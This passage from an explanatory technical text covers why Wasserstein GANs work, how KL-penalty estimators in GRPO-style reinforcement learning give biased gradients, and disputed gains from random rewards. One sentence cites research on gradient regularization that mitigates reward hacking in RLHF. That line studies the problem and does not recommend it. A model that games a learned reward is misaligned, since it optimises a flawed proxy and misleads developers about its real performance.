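over all functions f that never change faster than the distance between images. This limit is called a Lipschitz constraint. In a Wasserstein GAN, the second network, again called the critic, plays the role of f. The popular WGAN-GP version adds a gradient penalty that pushes the critic's slope towards 1.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, measured how close the critic's estimate gets to the true distance. They computed the exact distance between two fixed sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, which was 41.21, and then trained WGAN-GP critics on them for 300,000 updates with various settings. After correcting for the critics' slopes, the estimates were about a tenth of the exact distance. Real training is harder because the critic typically gets at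 most ten updates before the generator changes. On simple two-dimensional data, the true distance ended up 6.9 times as large as the estimate.

Another method, the c-transform, accurately measures the distance between two small batches. Stanczuk and colleagues used WGAN-GP and the c-transform to train networks of a modern design on photographs of faces. The c-transform produced blurry faces even though it estimated the distance between batches very well, while WGAN-GP estimated the distance badly but produced realistic faces.

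### Why accurate distances gave blurry faces

Stanczuk and colleagues give three reasons, which concern different steps between the true distance and the images.

The Wasserstein distance between two batches is a poor estimate of the distance between the distributions they came from. In d dimensions, the error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d), where n is the batch size. Common image data sets vary in roughly 20 independent ways, so halving the error takes about a million times as many images. Extrapolating from simulations with a 20-dimensional Gaussian, Stanczuk and colleagues estimate that an error of 0.1 would require more than 10²⁰ samples. The c-transform therefore gives an accurate distance only between the batches.

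The batch distance can also have false minima, where a bad generator gets a lower loss than a perfect one. Suppose each batch contains one point from a standard Gaussian. Two random points are on average √2 times as far apart as a random point is from the mean, so a generator that always outputs the mean gets a lower loss than one that copies the distribution perfectly. Larger batches allow better pairings, but this helps less in high dimensions. In Stanczuk and colleagues' simulations, always outputting the mean still gave the lower loss above about 15 dimensions.

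The same happened with faces. A batch of copies of the average face had an average distance of 47.91 from batches of real faces. A batch of cluster centers, each a blurry average of similar faces, had a distance of 39.44. Batches of real faces were further from one another than from either of these. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that optimal cluster centers are as close to the whole data set as any set of that many points can be. They did not extend the proof to random batches, but the faces generated with the c-transform looked much like the cluster centers.

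The Wasserstein distance depends on how the distance between two images is measured, and these methods compare images pixel by pixel. A slightly altered photograph can therefore be further from the original than a photograph of something else. To reduce the sampling problem, Stanczuk and colleagues tried the Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance that needs far fewer samples. The generated faces were still blurry, even when the researchers replaced the critic with an exact calculation for each batch.

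The evidence on pixel distance is the least conclusive. With little smoothing, the sampling problem remains, and with heavy smoothing, the objective is no longer the Wasserstein distance. The true distance between distributions is zero only when they are identical, so a perfect generator would still minimize it. Pixel distance matters because real generators are imperfect, and it determines which of them count as close.

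These results show that an accurate Wasserstein distance between batches is a bad training loss for images. They don't show how an accurate distance between the full distributions would perform, since nobody can estimate it. The title's claim that Wasserstein GANs work because they fail to approximate the Wasserstein distance is therefore stronger than the evidence. Still, minimizing that distance cannot explain why WGAN-GP produces good images.

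### What replaced distance minimization

Stanczuk and colleagues think the Lipschitz constraint explains much of the success of Wasserstein GANs, because it keeps the critic from changing too sharply between similar images. On this view, the constraint is a useful regularizer, although developers adopted it for another reason. When the researchers added such a constraint to an original GAN, whose objective doesn't require one, the GAN learned a simple two-dimensional distribution better. A flexible critic may also learn a better measure of similarity between images than pixel distance.

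Tuning may also account for some of the original advantage. Stanczuk and colleagues cite a comparison of seven kinds of GAN, each tested with 100 settings on four data sets, in which a well-tuned original GAN came close to WGAN-GP or beat it. WGAN-GP still performed well, but its loss gave it less of an advantage than its derivation suggested.

*Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport* (Milne, 2021) proves that the WGAN-GP objective corresponds to a different transport problem, one that penalizes moving too much probability along the same route. Even a perfectly trained critic would therefore not measure the ordinary Wasserstein distance. As with beam search, the theorem identifies another objective behind the method but does not show that this objective explains the good results.

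## Estimating the KL penalty in reinforcement learning

In contrastive learning and Wasserstein GANs, better estimates of the stated quantity often failed to improve the model or made it worse. For the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, however, the more exact method has mostly worked better. Developers must estimate this penalty from samples, and several common ways of doing so train the model on a wrong gradient, even when the estimate itself is correct on average.

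### Three estimators

The penalty KL(π ‖ π₀) is an average over every response the policy could write. There are far too many responses to add up, so training software estimates the average from responses that the policy has just sampled. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, described the estimators that most software now uses. For a sampled token y, let w = π₀(y)/π(y), the token's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the policy. The estimators are

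- K1 = −log w
- K2 = ½(log w)²
- K3 = w − 1 − log w

K1 is the quantity that the definition of KL divergence averages, so it is unbiased. It is also noisy, and *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* points out that it can be negative even though KL divergence never is. K3 adds w − 1 to K1. The expected value of w under the policy is the sum of the reference probabilities, which is 1, so the added term averages to zero and K3 is also unbiased. K2 is biased but close to the true value when the two models are similar.

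Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows each estimator's average and standard deviation for a single sample when the policy gives A a probability of 0.6 or 0.9.

| Estimator | Average at 0.6 | Standard deviation at 0.6 | Average at 0.9 | Standard deviation at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.368 | 0.659 |
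| K2 | 0.0199 | 0.004 | 0.285 | 0.337 |
| K3 | 0.0201 | 0.005 | 0.368 | 0.674 |

K3 is about 36 times less noisy than K1 near the reference, but slightly noisier at 0.9. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that K3's variance can be infinite when the two distributions differ greatly.

### In the reward or in the loss

Developers can subtract the estimate from each response's reward, as PPO usually does with K1, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it along with the rest of the loss. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1 and many later reasoning models, samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. GRPO adds K3 to the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers chose K3 because it is an unbiased estimator.

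An unbiased estimate of a value can still have a biased gradient. Let k(y) be any of the estimators. Its average is the sum of π(y)·k(y), and the product rule gives

∇ average of k = average of ∇k + average of k · ∇log π.

The first term comes from changes in the formula for k, and the second from changes in how often the policy samples each token. Placing k in the loss gives only the first term, because the software treats the samples as fixed, while placing it in the reward gives only the second. An estimator is therefore safe in a given place only if the term omitted there is zero or happens not to matter.

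Tang and Munos (2025) worked out the first term for all three estimators in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*.

For K1, ∇k is ∇log π. Its average is the sum of ∇π(y) over all y, which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Putting K1 in the loss therefore penalizes nothing and only adds noise. The second term is the whole gradient, so putting K1 in the reward is correct.

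For K2, ∇k is log(π/π₀) · ∇log π, which is K1 times ∇log π. K2 in the loss therefore has the same gradient as K1 in the reward, and this gradient is unbiased even though K2 is a biased estimate of the penalty.

For K3, ∇k is (1 − w) · ∇log π. The part without w averages zero. In the rest, w turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference model:

average over π of −w · ∇log π = average over π₀ of −∇log π = ∇KL(π₀ ‖ π).

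This is the gradient of the KL divergence taken in the other direction. All the pull towards the reference model comes from w − 1, the term that K3 adds to reduce noise. Doubling this term would leave the estimate unbiased but also double the pull.

These biases arise because the samples come from the policy being trained. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) considers samples from a fixed distribution instead. In that case, differentiating K1 or K3 gives the correct gradient for the divergence from that distribution to the policy, while differentiating K2 gives a biased gradient.

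### The two-token example

The table continues the two-token example and gives the average gradient of each penalty with respect to the logit of A, which is log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of A. Training moves against the gradient, so a positive gradient moves the policy back towards 0.5.

| Estimator and placement | Policy at 0.6 | Policy at 0.9 | Policy at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward, or K2 in the loss (intended) | 0.097 | 0.198 | 0.007 |
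| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the loss | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.499 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.003 | −0.202 | −0.492 |

Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. K3 in the loss has the gradient of the reversed KL divergence, which is close to the intended gradient when the policy is near the reference. It is twice as strong as intended when the policy gives one action a probability of 0.9, and about 70 times as strong at 0.999. K3 in the reward pushes the policy away from the reference, because its gradient is the intended one minus the reversed one. Using K3 in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient. At 0.9, the reward term contributes −0.202 and the loss term contributes 0.400, which add up to the intended 0.198.

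The gradient from K3 in the loss also varies widely between samples. At 0.999, the policy samples B about once in a thousand tries. That sample contributes a gradient of about 500, compared with about 6 for K1 in the reward, and the other 999 contribute almost nothing.

The gradient from K3 in the loss can also be too weak. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the policy has raised it to one half. The intended gradient is 2.30, but K3 in the loss gives 0.50. The reversed divergence mainly penalizes a policy for missing tokens that the reference model uses, not for adding others, as in Ji and colleagues' comparison of the two directions of the KL divergence.

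Combined with a reward, the reversed penalty leads to a different policy. Tang and Munos give its optimum as

π(y) = β · π₀(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. They confirmed in simulations with 100 options that K3 in the loss converges to this policy, while the correct gradient gets closer to the intended optimum as the number of samples grows.

The reversed divergence may still be a reasonable penalty if the developer intends to use it. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) proposes an estimator for it called K5. For each sample, K5 has the same gradient as K3 in the loss, but its value is an unbiased estimate of the reversed divergence, so a developer who monitors K5 tracks an estimate of the quantity that training lowers.

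### The effect on later tokens

A response has many tokens, and each one affects which tokens follow. Penalties in the loss usually apply to each token separately and ignore this effect. Suppose the policy and the reference model both choose between A and B with equal probability as the first token. After A, the rest of the response adds 2 to the KL divergence, and after B it adds nothing. The penalty on the first token alone has a gradient of zero, but the full penalty has a gradient of 0.5, because choosing A less often would reduce the later divergence.

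K1 in the reward includes this effect because it counts later penalties against each token. K2 in the loss gives the correct gradient for each token's own penalty but omits the token's effect on later penalties. A more precise estimator averages over every possible next token instead of using only the sampled one, which removes the noise from sampling that token. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) notes that this takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes all those probabilities anyway. Like K2 in the loss, however, the estimator has a gradient at each position that omits the effect on later positions.

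### Stable and collapsing runs

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested K1 and K3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of math competition questions. The reward was 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Every update used fresh samples from the current policy, and β ranged from 0.05 to 1.

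| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Intended minus reversed | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Reversed, token by token | Stable |

These results fit the derivations well. Stable runs with K1 in the loss performed like runs with no penalty. Shah and colleagues attribute the collapse with K3 in the reward to its high bias and variance. The two-token example suggests more specifically that this penalty rewards the policy for moving away from the reference model.

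They then compared the two stable methods on new problems. "In domain" means two other sets of mathematics problems, and "out of domain" means college physics, chemistry and biology questions. The table gives the average relative improvement from using K1 in the reward instead of K3 in the loss, at β = 0.05.

| Model | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.2% | 19.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.9% | 3.7% |

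A relative improvement of 6.2% would raise a score of 50% to 53.1%. The correct gradient gave better results on every test for both models, although the pattern of gains differed between them. In an experiment with Qwen at β = 0.1, placing K3 in both the reward and the loss also worked better than placing it in the loss alone. This supports the gradient explanation, because K3 has the correct gradient only when it is in both places.

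However, the comparison is weakened by using the same β for both methods, which does not guarantee the same strength of penalty. A larger β lowered the scores of both methods. If K3 in the loss penalizes more strongly at a given β, as it does in the two-token example, it might score worse because the penalty is too strong and not because it pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Shah and colleagues measured how far the policies had moved and how varied their output was, but neither measurement explained the difference in scores.

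Tang and Munos avoided this problem by comparing reward at equal KL divergence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and found that using K3 in the loss gave similar results to using the correct gradient. They suggest that the policies stayed close enough to the reference model for the two directions of the divergence to be nearly equal. Their main comparison used β = 0.001, a fiftieth of the smallest value in Shah and colleagues' runs with fresh samples.

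The direction mattered more when the models were far apart. Tang and Munos also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing the KL divergence alone. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while using K3 in the loss reduced it only slightly. Gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it fastest.

K3 in the loss can also be unstable. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) compared estimators in diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right, and applied each estimator to a whole response instead of to each token. K3 produced sudden spikes in the gradient, K1 let the policy drift without limit, and K2 was stable. Using whole responses makes K3's problem much worse because the token ratios multiply. If each of 100 tokens is 10% less probable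 under the policy than under the reference model, w for the response is about 38,000, while log w is only 10.5.

### When the correct penalty collapses

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, says that nearly every GRPO implementation gets the KL gradient wrong, and advises developers to put the KL penalty in the reward. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that GRPO training with the penalty in the reward collapsed for all three models tested.

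They identify GRPO's normalization as the cause. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Including the penalty in the rewards changes both the average and the standard deviation. For example, when every response in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in their penalties. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales those differences to have a standard deviation of 1, however small β is. Shah and colleagues' runs on MATH used an algorithm that only subtracts an average, which may be why including the penalty in the rewards was stable there.

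Yao and colleagues instead normalize the correctness rewards first, then subtract β times the sum of K1 over the current and later tokens. The table shows their average results over six mathematics benchmarks. Each benchmark score is the percentage of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 49.5% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
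| GRPO, penalty in the loss | 50.9% | 68.3% | 61.8% |
| GRPO, penalty in the reward | collapsed | collapsed | collapsed |
| Penalty added after normalization | 52.2% | 66.6% | 72.6% |

The more exact method was clearly best for the largest model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary penalty in the loss did better on average and on four of the six benchmarks. A correct gradient therefore helps only if the rest of the algorithm preserves it, and even then it doesn't always help.

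### Samples from an older policy

Training systems often generate a large batch of responses and then update the policy several times, so the samples come from a slightly older policy, π_old. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* that GRPO does not correct its KL term for this mismatch. Multiplying K3 by the ratio π(y)/π_old(y) corrects it by giving more weight to tokens that the current policy is more likely to choose than π_old was.

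*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the company that introduced GRPO, adopted a correction of the same form. It repairs the gradient as well as the estimate. The ratio depends on the current policy, so differentiating the product gives

ratio · (∇K3 + K3 · ∇log π),

which contains both terms of the product rule. This holds even for fresh samples, where the ratio equals 1 but its gradient is not zero. At a policy of 0.9 in the two-token example, it gives the intended 0.198.

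DeepSeek's stated reason is the problem with rare tokens. When the policy gives a sampled token a much lower probability than the reference model does, the original K3 puts an enormous weight on making it more probable. According to the report, the resulting noise builds up over many updates, lowers sample quality and makes training unstable.

The corrected gradient is exact only token by token. A correction for whole responses would multiply the ratios of all their tokens, and the product of 1,000 ratios of 1.01 is about 21,000. Shah and colleagues therefore note that such estimates are very noisy for long responses.

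They also tested the uncorrected methods on samples from policies 5, 10 or 20 updates old. They trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. None of the four methods has the correct gradient in this setting. Training was still stable with K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss, but unstable with K1 in the loss, K3 in the reward or no penalty. In a similar experiment on MATH, K1 in the reward again beat K3 in the loss on every test.

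### Training without a KL penalty

Some developers drop the penalty. This lets the policy explore further and saves the memory needed for the reference model. Liu and colleagues cite DAPO, a training recipe for reasoning models that omits the penalty to improve performance. DeepSeek reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better in domains such as mathematics. When Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to predict the inputs and outputs of computer programs, the run without a penalty did best.

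The evidence is mixed, though. In Yao and colleagues' tests, removing the ordinary penalty from the loss raised the largest model's score by about 3 points but lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's by about 9. Runs on older samples also became unstable without a penalty. One compromise is to keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. ProRL, a method for long training runs, does this with K2 in the loss.

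Training without a KL penalty can still have implicit regularization. For exponentiated gradient descent, limiting the number of steps has exactly the same effect as a KL penalty, and a short run of ordinary training may also leave the policy near its starting point. But this implicit regularization does not fully replace the penalty. In Tang and Munos's experiments on MATH, putting K1 in the loss, which amounts to having no penalty, moved the policy furthest from the reference model for a given reward.

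### Why the bias did not help

In Shah and colleagues' runs, the reward and the tests both checked whether the final answer was correct, so the reward overrated few solutions and a biased gradient could help little by avoiding them. The KL penalty probably matched the intended goal less closely than the reward did, since increasing β lowered the scores. Weakening the penalty might therefore have helped, but putting K1 in the loss removed it and added noise.

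A flawed reward would not by itself make this bias useful either. In the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy gives the overrated third response 32% of the time under the intended penalty and 45% under the reversed one. The bias favors that response because the reversed divergence does less to discourage responses that the reference model rarely gives. Even at its best β, the reversed penalty reaches an average value to people of only 0.43, compared with 0.47 for the intended one.

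Other kinds of inexactness can help when the reward is learned. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studied replacing the reference model with the current policy during training. If each round of training reached its exact optimum, k rounds would give

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β),

which is also the result of one round with β/k. In experiments, the two methods did reach equivalent scores from the reward model, but replacing the reference gave a significantly higher true reward. Since the exact solutions are identical, the paper looks for the explanation in the dynamics of optimization.

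## Clipped updates and random rewards

The KL penalty helps keep a policy from moving too far during training. GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how much each batch of samples can change a token's probability. In 2025, researchers trained a mathematics model with GRPO on rewards chosen by coin flip, and its test score rose by 21 points. They suspected that clipping caused the gain, while others attribute it to memorized test questions, poor measurement or the model's existing strength. The dispute continues.

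### How GRPO updates a policy

For each prompt, GRPO compares rewards within a group of responses from the current policy, π_old, usually 16 in the experiments below. Response i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Its normalized reward, called the advantage, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, their advantages are zero and the group has no effect on training.

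Every token in a response gets that response's advantage. The software usually makes several updates per batch, so the policy soon differs from π_old. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under π_old. GRPO raises the average over tokens of

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is usually 0.2. A token with a positive advantage stops affecting the gradient once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once ρ falls below 0.8.

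### The average update under coin flips

Now suppose a coin flip gives each response a reward of 1 or 0. Every policy then has an expected reward of 0.5, so every policy is an exact solution. Any consistent change in the policy must therefore come from something other than the stated objective.

Without clipping, the gradient is the average of A · ∇ρ. The advantages in a group sum to zero, and each response is equally likely to get any of them, so each has an expected advantage of zero. Since the coin flips are independent of the responses, the expected gradient is zero too. This holds however many responses are correct. If 12 of 16 are correct, on average 6 of those 12 get a reward and 6 do not.

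Individual updates still move the policy at random, and these moves can shift average probabilities in a consistent direction. Suppose a policy uses some method 10% of the time, and an update raises or lowers its log-odds by 1 with equal chance. The new probability is either 23.2% or 3.9%, which averages 13.6%. A method used 90% of the time would fall to 86.4% on average. When the average update is zero, the possible sources of a consistent gain are therefore the training procedure (including its noise), the model's existing abilities, and the way researchers measure the score.

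### The gains on MATH-500

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, with several kinds of reward and no KL penalty. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What training rewarded | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
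| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards eventually gave gains of 15 to 20 points at every tested chance of reward from 0.1% to 70%. At 0.1%, about 98% of groups contained no rewarded response, so only about one group in each batch of 64 prompts affected the policy.

Random rewards did not help most other models. They left Llama and OLMo2 models about where they started or made them worse, although correct rewards improved OLMo2. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on MATH-500 more slowly than the 7B model and gained only 4.9 points on another set of competition problems.

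Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its responses, although it could not run the code. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift would have added about 10 points, or roughly half of the gain.

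A separate test suggests that the habit itself affects accuracy. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. A procedure that strengthens existing habits could therefore help one model but not another.

### How clipping could favor likely answers

Clipping makes the average update nonzero for tokens outside its limits, even when rewards are random.

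| Ratio ρ | Effect of a positive advantage | Effect of a negative advantage | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Raises the probability | None | Raises it |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Raises the probability | Lowers it | None |
| Above 1.2 | None | Lowers the probability | Lowers it |

Clipping pulls tokens back towards their old probabilities, but Shao and colleagues point out that the pull is uneven. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore never resists random increases in that token's probability, but it does resist a fall below 0.68. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.016 and 0.024, and training can cross either one. On this account, likely tokens gain probability over time, which would implicitly regularize the model towards what it already tends to write.

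The DAPO paper had described a similar problem with informative rewards. A passage quoted in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* explains that the upper clipping limit restricts unlikely tokens much more than likely ones.

### Training without clipping

If this explanation is right, the gain should disappear without clipping. Shao and colleagues removed clipping in three ways. In one, they switched it off in the code. In the other two, they changed the batch sizes so that each batch produced only one update, which keeps every ratio at 1. Average token probability and code use both rose with clipping. Without it, average token probability stayed roughly constant, and accuracy showed no reliable gain.

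The evidence for the clipping explanation is weaker than it first appears. The runs with changed batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, so they had less chance to improve. When Shao and colleagues switched clipping off in the code, results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs reached high accuracy. They called the explanation a conjecture in their original paper but stated it more firmly in a February 2026 revision.

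In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared several training algorithms on random rewards. RLOO and REBEL, two methods that don't use GRPO's clipping, left performance flat, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a simple choice problem with no language model, GRPO favored options that started out more likely, but the basic policy gradient did not. This supports the idea that GRPO is biased towards likely choices, but not that the bias reliably improves reasoning. Oertell and colleagues attribute the reported gains to heuristics in the algorithms and to evaluation artifacts.

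Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got a different result with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In repeated runs, training without clipping often improved accuracy, while training with it sometimes lowered accuracy. Successful runs ended near 70% with clipping limits of 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and other runs failed to improve.

Chen and colleagues also bounded the size of the clipping effect. Clipping affected about 0.1% of tokens, and for typical settings the unclipped part of the objective was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. They conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal.

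The bound is inconclusive because it compares sizes, not averages. The unclipped part is random and mostly cancels out over many updates, while a consistent correction would accumulate. If the correction were one seventeenth as large as the noise and always pushed in the same direction, its total effect would exceed that of the noise after about 290 updates, and a run of 300 batches with eight updates each has 2,400. The real correction may be much smaller or less consistent, so repeated experiments are the better test.

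Those experiments are few and noisy. Chen and colleagues ran some settings six times. If each run had an even chance of success, a set of six would have at least five successes about one time in nine, and at most one success equally often. Two laboratories could therefore reach opposite conclusions by chance.

Their settings also differed. Chen and colleagues write that the earlier study's prompt did not ask for a boxed answer, although Shao and colleagues describe a system prompt that did. According to Chen and colleagues, Oertell's team used different training problems, a learning rate one fifth as high and a limit of 1,024 tokens per response.

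### Lower entropy

Chen and colleagues argue that clipping mainly affects entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's responses are. In their experiments with random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it.

In a policy with two options, unclipped noise can lower or raise entropy. With both options at 50%, entropy is 0.69. Raising or lowering the log-odds by 1 makes one option more likely, so entropy falls to 0.58. With the options at 90% and 10%, the same change raises entropy from 0.33 to 0.35 on average, because a move towards an even split adds more entropy than a move away from it removes. Chen and colleagues prove that, for small steps, noise raises entropy on average when the likelier option has a probability above about 82%. Clipping counteracts this by limiting how far token probabilities can move.

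Entropy does not determine whether random rewards help. Lower entropy could help a model that already favors correct answers by making it choose them more often, but accuracy sometimes improved as entropy rose. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems with clipping, entropy fell without a meaningful gain in accuracy.

### Memorized test questions

The habit that training strengthens might be recall of memorized problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each test problem and asked them to continue. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of problems, and its continuation contained the correct answer for 53.6%. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench problems released in May 2025, after the Qwen model came out, Qwen reproduced none exactly and answered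 2.0% correctly.

This is strong evidence that Qwen saw many MATH-500 problems in pretraining. To test whether memorization explains the gains, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. They trained on 700 problems of each length and tested on another 300. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B until it surpassed the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems and none on the 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined performance.

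Wu and colleagues accept that clipping favors likely tokens, so they disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about what it strengthens. A memorized answer is already likely, and clipping could make it more so. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified a circuit in Qwen2.5 that retrieves memorized solutions after training on spurious rewards. The circuit's trigger is in layers 18 to 20.

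However, the arithmetic test didn't only rule out memorized answers. Long expressions with decimal answers also need different skills from competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. Shao and colleagues made a closer comparison using AIME 2025, a competition held after the release of the models they tested. Rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, while random rewards had added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. This fits memorization, but each AIME test has only 30 questions, and the newer problems may also be less like the training data in other ways.

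### A low starting score

Some of the gain may come from a starting score that understated the model's ability. Shao and colleagues found that adding meaningless Latin placeholder text to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score from 49.4% to 68.8% without any training. That 19.4-point gain is nearly as large as the gain from random rewards.

Formatting explains only part of the prompt's effect. The grader could read 78.9% of answers with the default prompt and 84.1% with the placeholder text. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's official chat template greatly lowered the base model's score, and that training mostly restored the score to its level without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized evaluations. They argue that a claimed improvement in reasoning should at least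 beat what prompting alone can achieve.

### Gains in other models

Chen and colleagues reported that random rewards improved QwQ-32B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Memorization and Qwen's code habit alone should not produce gains in unrelated models on new problems. Without clipping, the Llama model improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, then collapsed when its gradients exploded. With clipping, its gains were similar to those of Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

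Neither model is a clean test of memorization. The Qwen team also developed QwQ, and Chen and colleagues note signs of MATH-500 contamination in the Llama model's base model and teacher model.

They propose that stronger models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most responses are correct. For a group of G responses with c correct, they define the damage as the total advantage that correct responses lose compared with accurate rewards, before dividing by the standard deviation. Its average is c(G − c)/G. With 16 responses, this is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. The average damage always equals the whole advantage that accurate rewards would have given, so random rewards give correct responses no advantage on average, however many are correct. The formula can help explain why accurate models train more steadily, but it doesn't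 explain why they improve.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that memorization isn't the only cause in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used newly generated arithmetic problems and two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B. One checkpoint came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from soon after the start of mid-training, which adds more task-focused data. They trained both on the same saved responses with the same random rewards. Each row of the table covers 16 runs.

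| Source of responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from identical data, so response quality can't be the whole explanation. Picking the best of 16 noisy runs also inflates the apparent effect. In the second row, the run that reached 80.0% gained 66.5 points, while the other 15 gained an average of 0.4. In the last row, the runs other than the best one still gained an average of about 11.7 points.

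In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs raised a mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. Since the training questions had no answers to learn, the model may have become better at responding to the instruction, for instance by showing its steps in the expected form.

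### Comparing the predictions

The main accounts make different predictions about random rewards.

| Explanation | New problems | No clipping | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping strengthens likely habits | Gain if the habits suit the problems | No consistent gain | Gain if their habits are useful |
| Training brings out memorized answers | No gain | No gain, if clipping drives the recall | Gain only if they memorized the test |
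| Algorithmic heuristics and poor baselines | Score may drift up or down | Flat | Score may drift up or down |
| Strong models suffer less damage | Gain if the model is already good at them | Gain still possible | Gain in strong models |

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic results support memorization as an explanation for Qwen's gains, but Mao and colleagues' results show that a model can gain without it. Tests without clipping gave conflicting results. Results from other models show that Qwen is not the only one that can benefit, but they don't identify what makes a model responsive. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) links effects like these to whether the model can already solve the target problems when allowed several attempts.

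Several of these causes could operate at once. A model might start with a poor prompt, have useful habits and remember some of the answers. *Checking the Checkers*, an October 2026 review, calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. A more decisive experiment would train one model with and without clipping on new competition problems, using a good prompt and many random seeds.

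### Giving the reward credit

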